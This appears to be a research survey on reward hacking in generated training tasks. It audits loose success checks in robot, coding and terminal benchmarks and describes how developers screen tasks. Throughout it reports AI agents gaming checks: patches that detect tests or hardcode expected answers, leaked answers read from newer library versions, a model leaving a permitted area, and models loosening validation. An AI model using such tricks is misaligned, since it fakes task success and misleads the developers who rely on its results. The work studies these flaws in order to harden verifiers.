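In the second task, the robot has to knock down a tower of ten blocks, each 1 metre high. The code measures the tower's height between the centres of the highest and lowest blocks, so the tower starts at 9 metres, and it counts as down at 1 metre or less. The robot earns:

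- 1 point for every time step it stays on the platform;
- the drop in the tower's height during each step, divided by the length of the step, dt;
- 10 points when the tower is down, which also ends the attempt.

Suppose an attempt can last N steps and the robot brings the tower down at step k. If D is the total drop, 8 to 9 metres, then

reward for toppling the tower = k + D/dt + 10

reward for standing still = N

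A robot that stays on the platform earns one point per time step, and each metre of height is worth as much as one second of survival. Toppling the tower therefore earns less than standing still if it ends the attempt more than 8 or 9 seconds plus ten time steps early. A dodgeball task from the same run counts 16 seconds of survival as success, although its description requires 60. If attempts at the tower also last 16 seconds, a robot that topples it in the first few seconds earns less than one that never moves.

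The robot can earn even more by knocking down most of the tower and then waiting. With three blocks left stacked, the measured height is 2 metres, so finishing the job earns at most as much as surviving for 2 seconds and ten steps. The training algorithm discounts later rewards by 0.3% per step, which weakens the incentive to wait but removes it only if the simulation runs at well over a hundred steps per second.

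Eight of the 21 published tasks reward survival and end on success. A rule that attempts with a survival reward may end only on failure would forbid this design, but it appears only in an ablation's prompt. In the tower task, deleting the condition that ends the attempt when the tower falls would solve the problem. The robot would then earn the 10-point bonus again at every remaining step, so it would earn the most by finishing early.

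A third task has the same fault in its reward and its success check. The robot has to push a cube into a target zone, but the code measures the robot's distance to the zone and stores it under a name that refers to the cube. A robot that drives into the zone without the cube passes the check and earns 5 extra points for every step it stays there. Because the reward and the check share the error, comparing them would not reveal it. The previous task in the run is almost identical and measures the cube's distance correctly, but it has a different fault, which is that it ends on success. The later task looks like a revision that fixed this fault and introduced the distance error.

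### Why the judge missed them

The judge received the code, so it had the information it needed to find the loose success check. But none of the reasons its prompt gives for accepting a task depend on how strict the check is. Using a box as a step is a new idea in an archive full of bridges, so the judge should accept the wall task for its novelty even if the check is loose. To find the fault, a model has to look for the least a robot could do to pass. Names such as "jump_on_wall" make that harder because they describe what the generator intended, not what the code measures.

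Novel tasks may be more likely to have rewards that an agent can earn without doing the task. For a familiar task, such as reaching a platform, the check takes one measurement of the robot's position, and the generator has working examples to copy. If the robot must push, climb and then jump, the check requires a record of three events in order.

Training can then hide the faults. The archive would record a robot that only touches the wall as having learned to climb it. The generator could later be given that code as a successful example, and the robot could start a similar task from a policy that has never climbed anything. The tower's reward can cause the opposite error, because the system records a robot that has learned to wait as unable to topple the tower. If a clumsy robot knocks the tower over before it learns that waiting earns reward, the system records a success and nobody has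 a reason to check the reward.

These are the clearest cases in the published code, so they don't show how common such faults are. Estimating that requires a systematic audit, and the largest audits cover programming and computer tasks.

### Attacking tests that engineers had checked

In most programming tasks, the tests are both the reward and the success check. Rajan measured how often these tests accept a wrong solution, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where three engineers had screened each task. These were the first 50 tasks in the set, minus one whose correct solution failed to run properly, and they cover only two software projects.

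A language model acting as the attacker read the problem, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches and compared each passing patch with the correct fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the correct fix on at least one input.

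| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable tasks where the difference appears on a case in the problem description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the correct fix, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends as much on the attacker as on the tests. Each of Sonnet 5.5's three runs in the second row found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but together they found 35, so even a strong attacker misses some in a single run. The last column is the safer estimate, because a patch can differ from the official fix on some obscure input and still be a valid solution. The bottom row is closest to training conditions, because an agent in training doesn't see the correct fix.

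The wrong patches tended to handle only what the tests checked. Some detected that a test was running, some worked only for the file names in the test, and one just returned the expected answer. Human screening had not removed such weaknesses. Even in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 5.5 found hacks for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. For another 35, Rajan couldn't determine whether the passing patches were correct.

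Some recent sets are less vulnerable. The same kind of attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in the programming benchmark DeepSWE, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science. These tests used newer tasks and a slightly different procedure, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

Rajan also had a model write tests to close the gaps. A repair counted only if the correct solution passed the new test and the known wrong one failed it. By this standard, the method repaired all the hackable tasks found in these four benchmarks, though each new test proves only that one known shortcut no longer works. On eight DeepSWE tasks where submitted solutions had turned out to be wrong, the new tests rejected 31 of the 437 patches that had passed the old ones. Models had reviewed 12 of these 31 patches and confirmed that they were wrong. The other 19 had not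 been reviewed.

### 409 hackable terminal tasks

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, covering 1,860 tasks from five collections in which an agent operates a computer by typing commands. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) attempted the tasks with instructions to pass without doing the work. They couldn't see the code of the success checks.

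A language model judged three quarters of the 4,848 passing attempts to be hacks. These hacks occurred in 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks were hackable.

The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack by hand and found no false alarms. If those 49 were typical, the true share of false alarms is probably below 6%. They checked only reported hacks, so the check can't show how many the attackers or the judge missed. The title of an earlier dataset by several of the same researchers gives the same number of hacks but only 331 tasks, so the exact share of tasks with a reported hack is a little uncertain.

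Many of the flaws resemble those in OMNI-EPIC, in that the check measures something that usually accompanies success but can occur without it. In one task, the agent has to change a setting, but the check searches a file for a line of text, so an inactive comment passes. In another, the agent has to write a program that diagnoses failing disks, but a program that guesses from the file names passes. Some tasks have several independent flaws. One, about configuring a virtual display, could be passed in three ways without doing the task, so fixing one flaw would have left two.

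### Repairing success checks automatically

Zeng and colleagues also built a system that repairs the checks. It first moves the check to a separate computing environment that the agent can't alter, and copies over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. It then repeats three steps, up to 15 times:

1. An attacking model reads the check's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a second model changes the check or the list of files copied over.
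3. The system accepts the change only if a review finds that the task still has the same requirements, known honest solutions still pass, and a model can solve the task again from scratch.

Weaker models made the repairs, and the researchers then tested the result against stronger models. The table shows the success rates of one stronger model, Claude Opus 5, before and after the repairs.

| Tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without the check's code | Attacks with the check's code |
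|---|---|---|---|
| 102 from Terminal-Bench | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| 155 from SETA, a generated collection | 95.3% → 90.3% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |
| 53 from KernelBench, on speeding up programs | 98.7% → 98.1% | 93.1% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |

The repairs made cheating much harder for an attacker that couldn't see the checking code, but an attacker that could see it still succeeded most of the time, so many flaws remained. After the repairs, the generated SETA tasks, which are the most relevant here, were the least secure against an attacker that couldn't see the code. Attacks on these tasks had a high success rate before the repairs partly because the researchers took them from a collection of tasks already known to be hackable.

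Separating the check from the agent accounted for much of the improvement. On Terminal-Bench, separation alone, without any repairs by a model, reduced the success rate of attacks made without access to the code from 69.9% to 30.1%. Separation wouldn't help OMNI-EPIC, because its robot can't edit files and its faults lie in what the code measures.

When the researchers removed the safeguards in step 3, Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal-Bench fell to 71.2%, because stricter checks had begun to reject legitimate solutions. Repairs aimed only at stopping cheating can therefore make a task unsolvable.

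### Reading a task or attacking it

An attacker can demonstrate a flaw that a judge could only flag as possible from reading the task. The table compares the audits above with the one by Yao and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 read terminal tasks without running them.

| Method | Flaws found | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads the task (Yao and colleagues) | Weak tests in 40.4% of 14,399 tasks | A second model disputed 11 of 105 reported faults of all kinds | One reading per task |
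| A model writes wrong solutions, and a computer runs them (Rajan) | 22.4% to 57.8% of 49 tasks | 3 of 14 reported tasks before comparison with the correct fix | About 3 cents per task with Sonnet 4, plus running the tests |
| Agents try to cheat (Zeng and colleagues) | 22% of 1,860 tasks | None in 49 tasks checked by hand | Attempts by three strong agents per task |

The rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Rajan's early repair experiments allow a more direct comparison, because a judge read each new test and predicted whether it would stop a particular wrong patch, and Rajan then ran the tests. Of the judge's 61 positive verdicts that could be settled, only 31 were right. In one experiment, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

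Those figures are for a judge of repairs, which may be harder to assess than original tasks. But a judge of generated tasks also needs to predict what code will do on a particular input to find a loose check, and running the code is more reliable than predicting the result.

Attackers also produce false alarms. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the correct fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. An audit that counts every pass by an attacker as a hack will therefore reject good tasks. Rajan could compare the patches with an official solution, but a newly generated task may not have one.

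An agent's failure to cheat on a task is weak evidence that the task is sound. Rajan gave an agent an hour per task to find a way to cheat on Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades results such as measurements and maps. The agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then damaged correct results in known ways and submitted them to the graders. This test needed no language model, and it exposed loose grading in 5 of 40 tasks. One grader accepted a table with its key values missing because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value. The agent had attempted four of the five loosely graded tasks without finding the weakness.

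Reading a check's code is most useful as preparation for attacking it. In an ablation by Zeng and colleagues, the attacking model couldn't see the code during the repairs, so it found fewer flaws to repair. Opus 5 then succeeded in 25.8% of its attacks on the Terminal-Bench tasks repaired this way, compared with 12.1% on those repaired by the full system.

A similar approach could work for OMNI-EPIC, although its robot can't attempt a new task without training first. A model could instead read the task's code and write a short script for the robot, such as driving to the target zone without the cube, and the simulator could run it before training. This would immediately reveal the flaw in the cube task. The tower task needs a test that compares the reward for finishing with the reward for standing still, because its success check is roughly right and a search only for false successes would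 find little wrong.

### Do agents find these flaws in training?

These audits may exaggerate the danger, because the attackers had instructions to cheat and some could see the tests. An agent in training may solve the task as intended and never find the flaw. In OMNI-EPIC, a robot learned to cross a bridge even though standing still also earned reward.

Rajan's study of existing training data gives this objection some support. It covers three public datasets of programming attempts that earned full reward. In each, Rajan compared a selection of the submitted patches with the correct fixes. Models then reviewed the patches that behaved differently from the correct fix on a case in the problem description.

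| Training data | Rewarded attempts examined | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

These rates are well below the share of hackable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that most rewarded attempts solve the problem. The rates are uncertain because no person labelled the fixes, and the SWE-smith rate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two models' reviews. On Open-SWE-Traces, 2.3% is a lower bound because Rajan left some doubtful cases out of the final review.

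Most of the wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces were incomplete or broke something else. Two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work, so a patch could earn full reward without addressing the problem. SWE-smith contains more blatant cases, including a patch that checked for the tests' random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. So agents do sometimes exploit flaws without being set up as attackers, but careless work that the tests fail to catch may be the more common problem.

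Developers had collected the SWE-smith and R2E-Gym attempts for another model to imitate. Reinforcement learning gives the agent many more chances to find a flaw, and it rewards the agent for finding one. If each attempt has a probability q of finding it, then

chance of finding it within n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the agent has a probability q = 0.001 of finding the flaw on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. Once the agent finds the flaw, the reward makes the same behaviour more likely, so q rises. A rate measured on a fixed set of attempts may understate how often the agent exploits the flaw later in training. The calculation also assumes that the agent keeps exploring, but it may stop if it first learns an honest solution that succeeds nearly every time, because further training would then do little to change its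 behaviour.

Weak tests also seem to raise success rates slightly. Rajan examined 134 sets of results submitted to SWE-bench and found that models passed hackable tasks much more often than other tasks that people had rated as equally difficult. Most of the gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier to pass at all, but a modest difference remained after accounting for this (p = 0.014). A curriculum based on success rates can therefore treat a hackable task as somewhat easier than it is.

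The evidence on what agents learn from flawed rewards is mixed. Rajan cites a reinforcement-learning experiment on simple Python problems in which leaky tests changed the score on unseen problems by only 0.20 points. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, unfiltered tasks also produced most of the improvement. But Rajan also cites *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which reports better training results after its developers strengthened the tests, and the agents in DiCode largely ignored their assigned goals until Mitsides and colleagues changed the reward.

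Average scores may also miss the more serious harm, which is misalignment beyond the training tasks. Rajan cites work by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, who found that models that learned to hack rewards in real programming environments also acted against their developers' intentions in other situations. If a few flawed tasks can have that effect, even a low rate of hacking may be harmful, and a benchmark of programming skill might not reveal the misalignment.

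Neither Rajan nor Zeng and colleagues trained agents on the original and repaired versions of the same tasks. Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. It could show how much a flawed check reduces the skill agents gain, and whether agents trained on repaired tasks are also less likely to cheat on new ones.

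## What developers report from large-scale training

Companies that train large models on generated tasks handle far more tasks than the audits covered, and several have described how they screen them. Reflection AI explains how it chose the tasks for Beam, the open-weight language model it trained in its run of 100 million rollouts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) does the same for a family of models that write code, operate software and build websites. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) presents a public collection of tasks in which an agent manages a small database, such as a spa's bookings. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays 3D video games and can practise tasks that another model sets. These accounts show which checks the developers thought worth running, but they seldom include enough figures to judge how well the checks work.

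### How many tasks they reject

Reflection AI began with several million tasks from open-source projects, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. If "several" means at least three, it discarded about two thirds or more. The discarded tasks include both faulty ones and ones that were too easy or too hard, so this share isn't a fault rate. Reflection AI doesn't say how many of either kind came from generators.

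Reflection AI's figure for office work, where an agent has to produce something like a report or a spreadsheet, is more informative. A model wrote each task around a real document and had up to ten rounds of revision to pass eight automatic checks and nine criteria scored by a judge from the same model family. Reflection AI then had a different model family vote three times on whether each task had any of five kinds of defect, and kept about 42% of the tasks.

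The second family rejected 58% of the tasks that the first had approved. Either the first judge passed many bad tasks or the second rejected many good ones, and Reflection AI doesn't report having people read a sample to find out. There is some reason to suspect the first judge, because the writer received its feedback on every criterion and could keep changing a task until that judge approved it, whether or not the task had improved.

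Prime Intellect doesn't report how many tasks it rejected. Its collection has 1,040 families of tasks with five difficulty levels each, which would make 5,200 tasks, but it contains 4,504. The missing 13% may be levels for which the generator never produced a correct task, though Prime Intellect's post doesn't explain the gap. Neither number includes discarded drafts. *MiMo-V2.6* and *SIMA 2* don't report how many tasks their developers rejected either.

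### Running a task before reading it

The simplest check on a software task is to run it. The success check should fail at the start and pass once a reference solution has done the work. One of Prime Intellect's tasks is to book Sarah a Swedish massage with any available therapist who does massage. The generator writes the database, the booking tools, the instruction, a reference solution and the success check, and the task goes forward only if

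check(starting database) = 0

check(database after the reference solution) = 1

This proves that some sequence of actions passes the check, but it doesn't prove that the check matches the instruction, because one model wrote both. The code for Sarah's task only checks that a matching appointment exists, so an agent that also booked her other treatments would pass. A harder task in the same family may have the opposite fault. Prime Intellect describes the task's budget as $195, but the printed instruction gives the agent $200. If the check enforces $195, an agent that spends $198 would fail despite doing what the customer asked. The post doesn't include that check, so the discrepancy may exist only in the write-up.

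Xiaomi repeats such tests eight times to find checks that give different results on different runs. A check that goes wrong in one run out of ten has a 57% chance of going wrong at least once in eight runs. For tasks in which an agent types commands at a terminal, Reflection AI runs the reference solution and a script that does nothing five times each.

Models then read the tasks that run. Reflection AI defines a high-quality task as one with "zero noise" in its reward, and its second reading of each software task is strict. The judge answers three questions without seeing the reference solution:

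- Could the agent work out every tested requirement from what it can see?
- Do the tests enforce the behaviour the task asks for?
- Could a trivial or incomplete solution pass?

Each question goes to a model three times, and one valid objection among the nine answers is enough to reject the task. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound task, this rule would reject 37% of sound tasks. A company with millions of candidate tasks can accept that loss, but one that pays people to write each task probably can't.

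Two more judges can run code. One checks for tests that are too strict by looking for a reasonable solution they would reject, and builds that solution where practical. The other checks for tests that are too loose. It writes down what the task requires before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to produce wrong solutions that pass them. OpenAI and Rajan both found these faults in tasks that engineers had screened.

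Xiaomi looks for the same faults in finished attempts. A coding agent tries each task four times. An auditing agent receives the attempts with the tests and the reference solution, and first states what a correct solution has to do. It then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. If it considers a rewarded attempt wrong, the tests may be too loose. If it considers an unrewarded attempt right, the tests may be too strict or the environment may be broken. Xiaomi doesn't report how often the auditor is right. Four is also a small number of attempts. If each has a one in ten chance of hitting a gap in the tests, all four will miss it 66% of the time.

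For cybersecurity tasks, Xiaomi rejected model judges because they gave different verdicts on the same submission. In these tasks, an agent has to reproduce a known bug by making a program crash. A simple program then compares the type and location of the crash with the original bug report. The task description comes from the same report, which prevents the kind of mismatch between instruction and check that may have affected the spa's budget. This method works only where a trustworthy record of the right answer already exists.

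### Making tasks harder until a model fails

Prime Intellect describes task creation as a game between two agents. The generator, a copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.1, starts with an easy task. A second agent, GPT-5-mini, tries it 20 times, and the task is accepted if at least 80% of the attempts succeed. The generator then makes it harder in four steps, for example by enlarging the database, adding useless tools, setting a budget or putting spelling mistakes in the request. Each family of tasks must use at least five of nine such methods. Each step has its own target for GPT-5-mini's success rate, and the generator revises any task that misses it.

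| Level | Target for GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, average | GLM-5.1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80–100% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 60–80% | 75.7% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 40–60% | 60.1% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 20–40% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 0–20% | 25.1% | 79.2% |

At the three hardest levels, GPT-5-mini's average is above the top of the target range, so some accepted tasks must be easier than intended. Chance could explain part of this. If GPT-5-mini's true solve rate on a task is 30%, there is a 24% chance that it solves the task in four or fewer of 20 attempts (20%), which would be low enough to put the task in the hardest level. The larger problem is that GLM-5.1 solves 79% of the hardest tasks. Prime Intellect acknowledges that a model of that strength has little left to learn from the collection and plans to use a stronger one to set the difficulty.

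The targets also reward the generator for anything that lowers the success rate, including an expected answer that is debatable. In the spa's hardest task, a pregnant customer asks for a massage with soft pressure. The database lists the prenatal massage as medium pressure and the couples massage as light, and the check requires the couples massage. GLM-5.1 usually books the prenatal one and succeeds only 22% of the time. Prime Intellect sees this as a failure to consult the data, and the customer did ask for soft pressure. But a person at the front desk might also hesitate to book a couples massage for one pregnant woman. If people disagree about the answer, a low success rate reflects that disagreement as well as the task's difficulty.

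Reflection AI drops a terminal task if a strong model fails it *k* times, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the task impossible. It doesn't report *k*, so outsiders can't estimate how many hard but solvable tasks the filter removed. Yao and colleagues' two-attempt filter probably removed some tasks of this kind.

Reflection AI also compares a strong model with a weak one. If the weak model does better on a mathematics question, it discards the question because the reference answer is probably wrong. It keeps a web-search question only if the strong model leads by at least 12.5 percentage points or the weak one never succeeds. The comparison is close to the two-agent estimate of regret, and it can detect wrong reference answers that a single success rate would hide. It fails when both models make the same mistake as the reference answer.

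During training, Reflection AI uses other judges to examine software tasks that the agent has failed on every attempt. These judges are meant to separate tasks that are really difficult from those with unclear instructions, broken environments or grading errors. OMNI-EPIC's archive gives all of these the same label. Reflection AI doesn't report how many tasks fell into each group.

### Shortcuts that the checks missed

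Reflection AI's terminal tasks had to pass more than 15 checks by a judge that could use tools, and the company widened the definitions as new flaws turned up. For example, some generated tasks asked the agent to work out how a "black-box" program behaved by using it, but the agent had access to the program file and could take it apart instead. Such a task can be solvable and have a correct success check, yet still fail to teach the intended skill. The judges checked for this flaw only after somebody noticed it in a batch of tasks.

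Reflection AI built an adversarial agent to find hackable tasks before training. It gave the agent a catalogue of known tricks and told it to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution, then removed every terminal task on which the agent succeeded. Removing tasks avoids the side effects that Zeng and colleagues found with repairing them, but it may discard sound tasks if some of the "exploits" were correct solutions, as in Rajan's audit. Reflection AI does not report how many tasks it removed or how it confirmed the hacks.

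Xiaomi's main problem was leaked answers. One agent, asked to fix a bug in an old version of the testing tool pytest, installed a newer version and read its source code. The tests in such a task may be good even though the agent can find the answer elsewhere. Xiaomi deleted later versions and leftover files, cut off network access, and had a "hack agent" search for remaining leaks. The hack agent found many routes that nobody had seen in training. Each cleanup exposed more, and Xiaomi continued until the agent could no longer find an exploit in any environment. This shows only that one attacker found no more exploits, which was weak evidence of soundness in Rajan's test of scientific tasks.

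Both companies continued screening after training began. At Reflection AI, a judge read software and terminal solutions that had passed their tests, and solutions it flagged as hacks earned no credit for correctness. The company updated the judge's instructions during the run as the model being trained found new hacks, which shows that some hackable tasks had passed all the earlier screening.

According to *MiMo-V2.6*, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training, which could still mean up to about 500 hacks in each training step of roughly 25,000 rollouts. The grader confirms a hack when a solution depends on an outside or leaked answer, so the figure may leave out wrong solutions that pass a weak test.

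An outside company, Gray Swan, tested the finished Beam model on tasks that it could complete honestly or by breaking a stated rule. In a security exercise, Beam left the permitted area in 0 of 5 attempts when it could succeed inside it, and in 4 of 5 when it couldn't. In 6 of 44 attempts, it also adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests. Without a comparison to a version of Beam trained on unscreened tasks, these results don't establish whether the screening helped. But they suggest a reason to remove impossible tasks besides saving computation, and Reflection AI warns that impossible questions can lead to hacking.

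### When a model sets the task and scores the video

Commercial video games rarely give other programs access to their internal state, so developers can't write an exact success check for most things a player might do. The SIMA Team uses Gemini models instead. One model, the task setter, runs alongside the game and gives the agent instructions it can probably carry out from where it is. Another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The score depends on whether the agent did the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

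The developers influence the tasks through the task setter's prompt, which can include the agent's recent scores so that the setter focuses on weak skills. No separate judge accepts or rejects the tasks. The agent struggled with the crafting menu in ASKA, a survival game it had not trained on, and the setter kept assigning crafting tasks until the agent learned to use the menu.

The SIMA Team first tested the scoring on a fixed set of tasks that people had written for ASKA. The original agent succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, the agents scored above 50 on every task, and their average exceeded that of experienced human players. But the scores came from the same model whose scores the agent had been trained to raise, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases, including the bias towards reporting success that Navasardyan and colleagues found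 in such models.

A second experiment depends less on the scorer. After an agent trained on tasks from the Gemini setter, people gave it instructions and watched how far it got in the game. It built a shelter within an hour, much further than the original agent got.

The SIMA Team also trained the agent in worlds produced by Genie 3, a model that generates a realistic scene and updates it as the agent moves. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it in natural scenes. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. All of these scores came from the same Gemini scorer. *SIMA 2* doesn't report who wrote the Genie 3 tasks, or how often a generated world made a task impossible.

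People did more of the checking in the agent's earlier training. They suggested most of the tasks, and the team kept only those that a person could finish within a time limit, which directly proved that the tasks were solvable. In evaluations that had no automatic check, five people rated each video. In the self-improvement experiments, people compared pairs of videos from a small collection, and the team adjusted the scoring prompt to match their preferences. The paper reports no human review of the tasks that Gemini set.

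### What a developer's report can't count

| Project | Tasks rejected | What people read or watched | Same training without the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Several million cut to nearly one million, for all reasons | Experts checked the judges' verdicts, and people reviewed some tasks and rollouts | Not reported |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Not reported | No human reading reported | Only for the grader of attempts |
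| General Agent | Not reported | No human reading reported | Not reported |
| SIMA 2 | Not reported | Pairs of videos and the final agent's play, but no reported review of generated tasks | Not reported |

Of the four developers, only Reflection AI reports that people checked a judge of tasks, and it doesn't say how many verdicts they examined or how many were wrong. Prime Intellect ran more than 1,000 generators in parallel for several days with what it calls "barely any supervision".

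Xiaomi trained its smaller model on code with and without the grader that reads attempts during training. Without the grader, attempts grew so long that many reached the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve, whereas with it the pass rate was still improving at step 52. Separate audits found that the model trained without the grader more often hid errors, loosened validation or changed settings to suit the tests. This is useful evidence for judging attempts but not for judging tasks, which could have been equally good or bad in both runs. The grader also rewarded tidy code, so catching hacks may account for little of the difference.

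The other training results have no such comparison. When Prime Intellect trained a model on its tasks, the average reward on those tasks rose from 30% to about 70%, but learning to exploit a loose check would also raise the reward. A model trained to imitate GLM-5.1's attempts improved from 18.9% to 52.3% on an outside test of tool use, which is better evidence that the tasks teach something useful. Neither result shows what the screening added. Companies have little reason to publish a screen that failed, and repeating a large training run without one would cost millions of dollars. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for its larger model.

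A developer could cheaply estimate how many faulty tasks its checks accepted by having people examine a random sample of the accepted tasks. If careful reviewers found no faults in 300 tasks, the share of faulty tasks would probably be below 1%, not counting faults the reviewers overlooked. None of the four reports such a sample. Prime Intellect has published its whole collection, and Xiaomi has released about 7,000 of its training tasks with their success checks, so outsiders can now make this estimate for those two.
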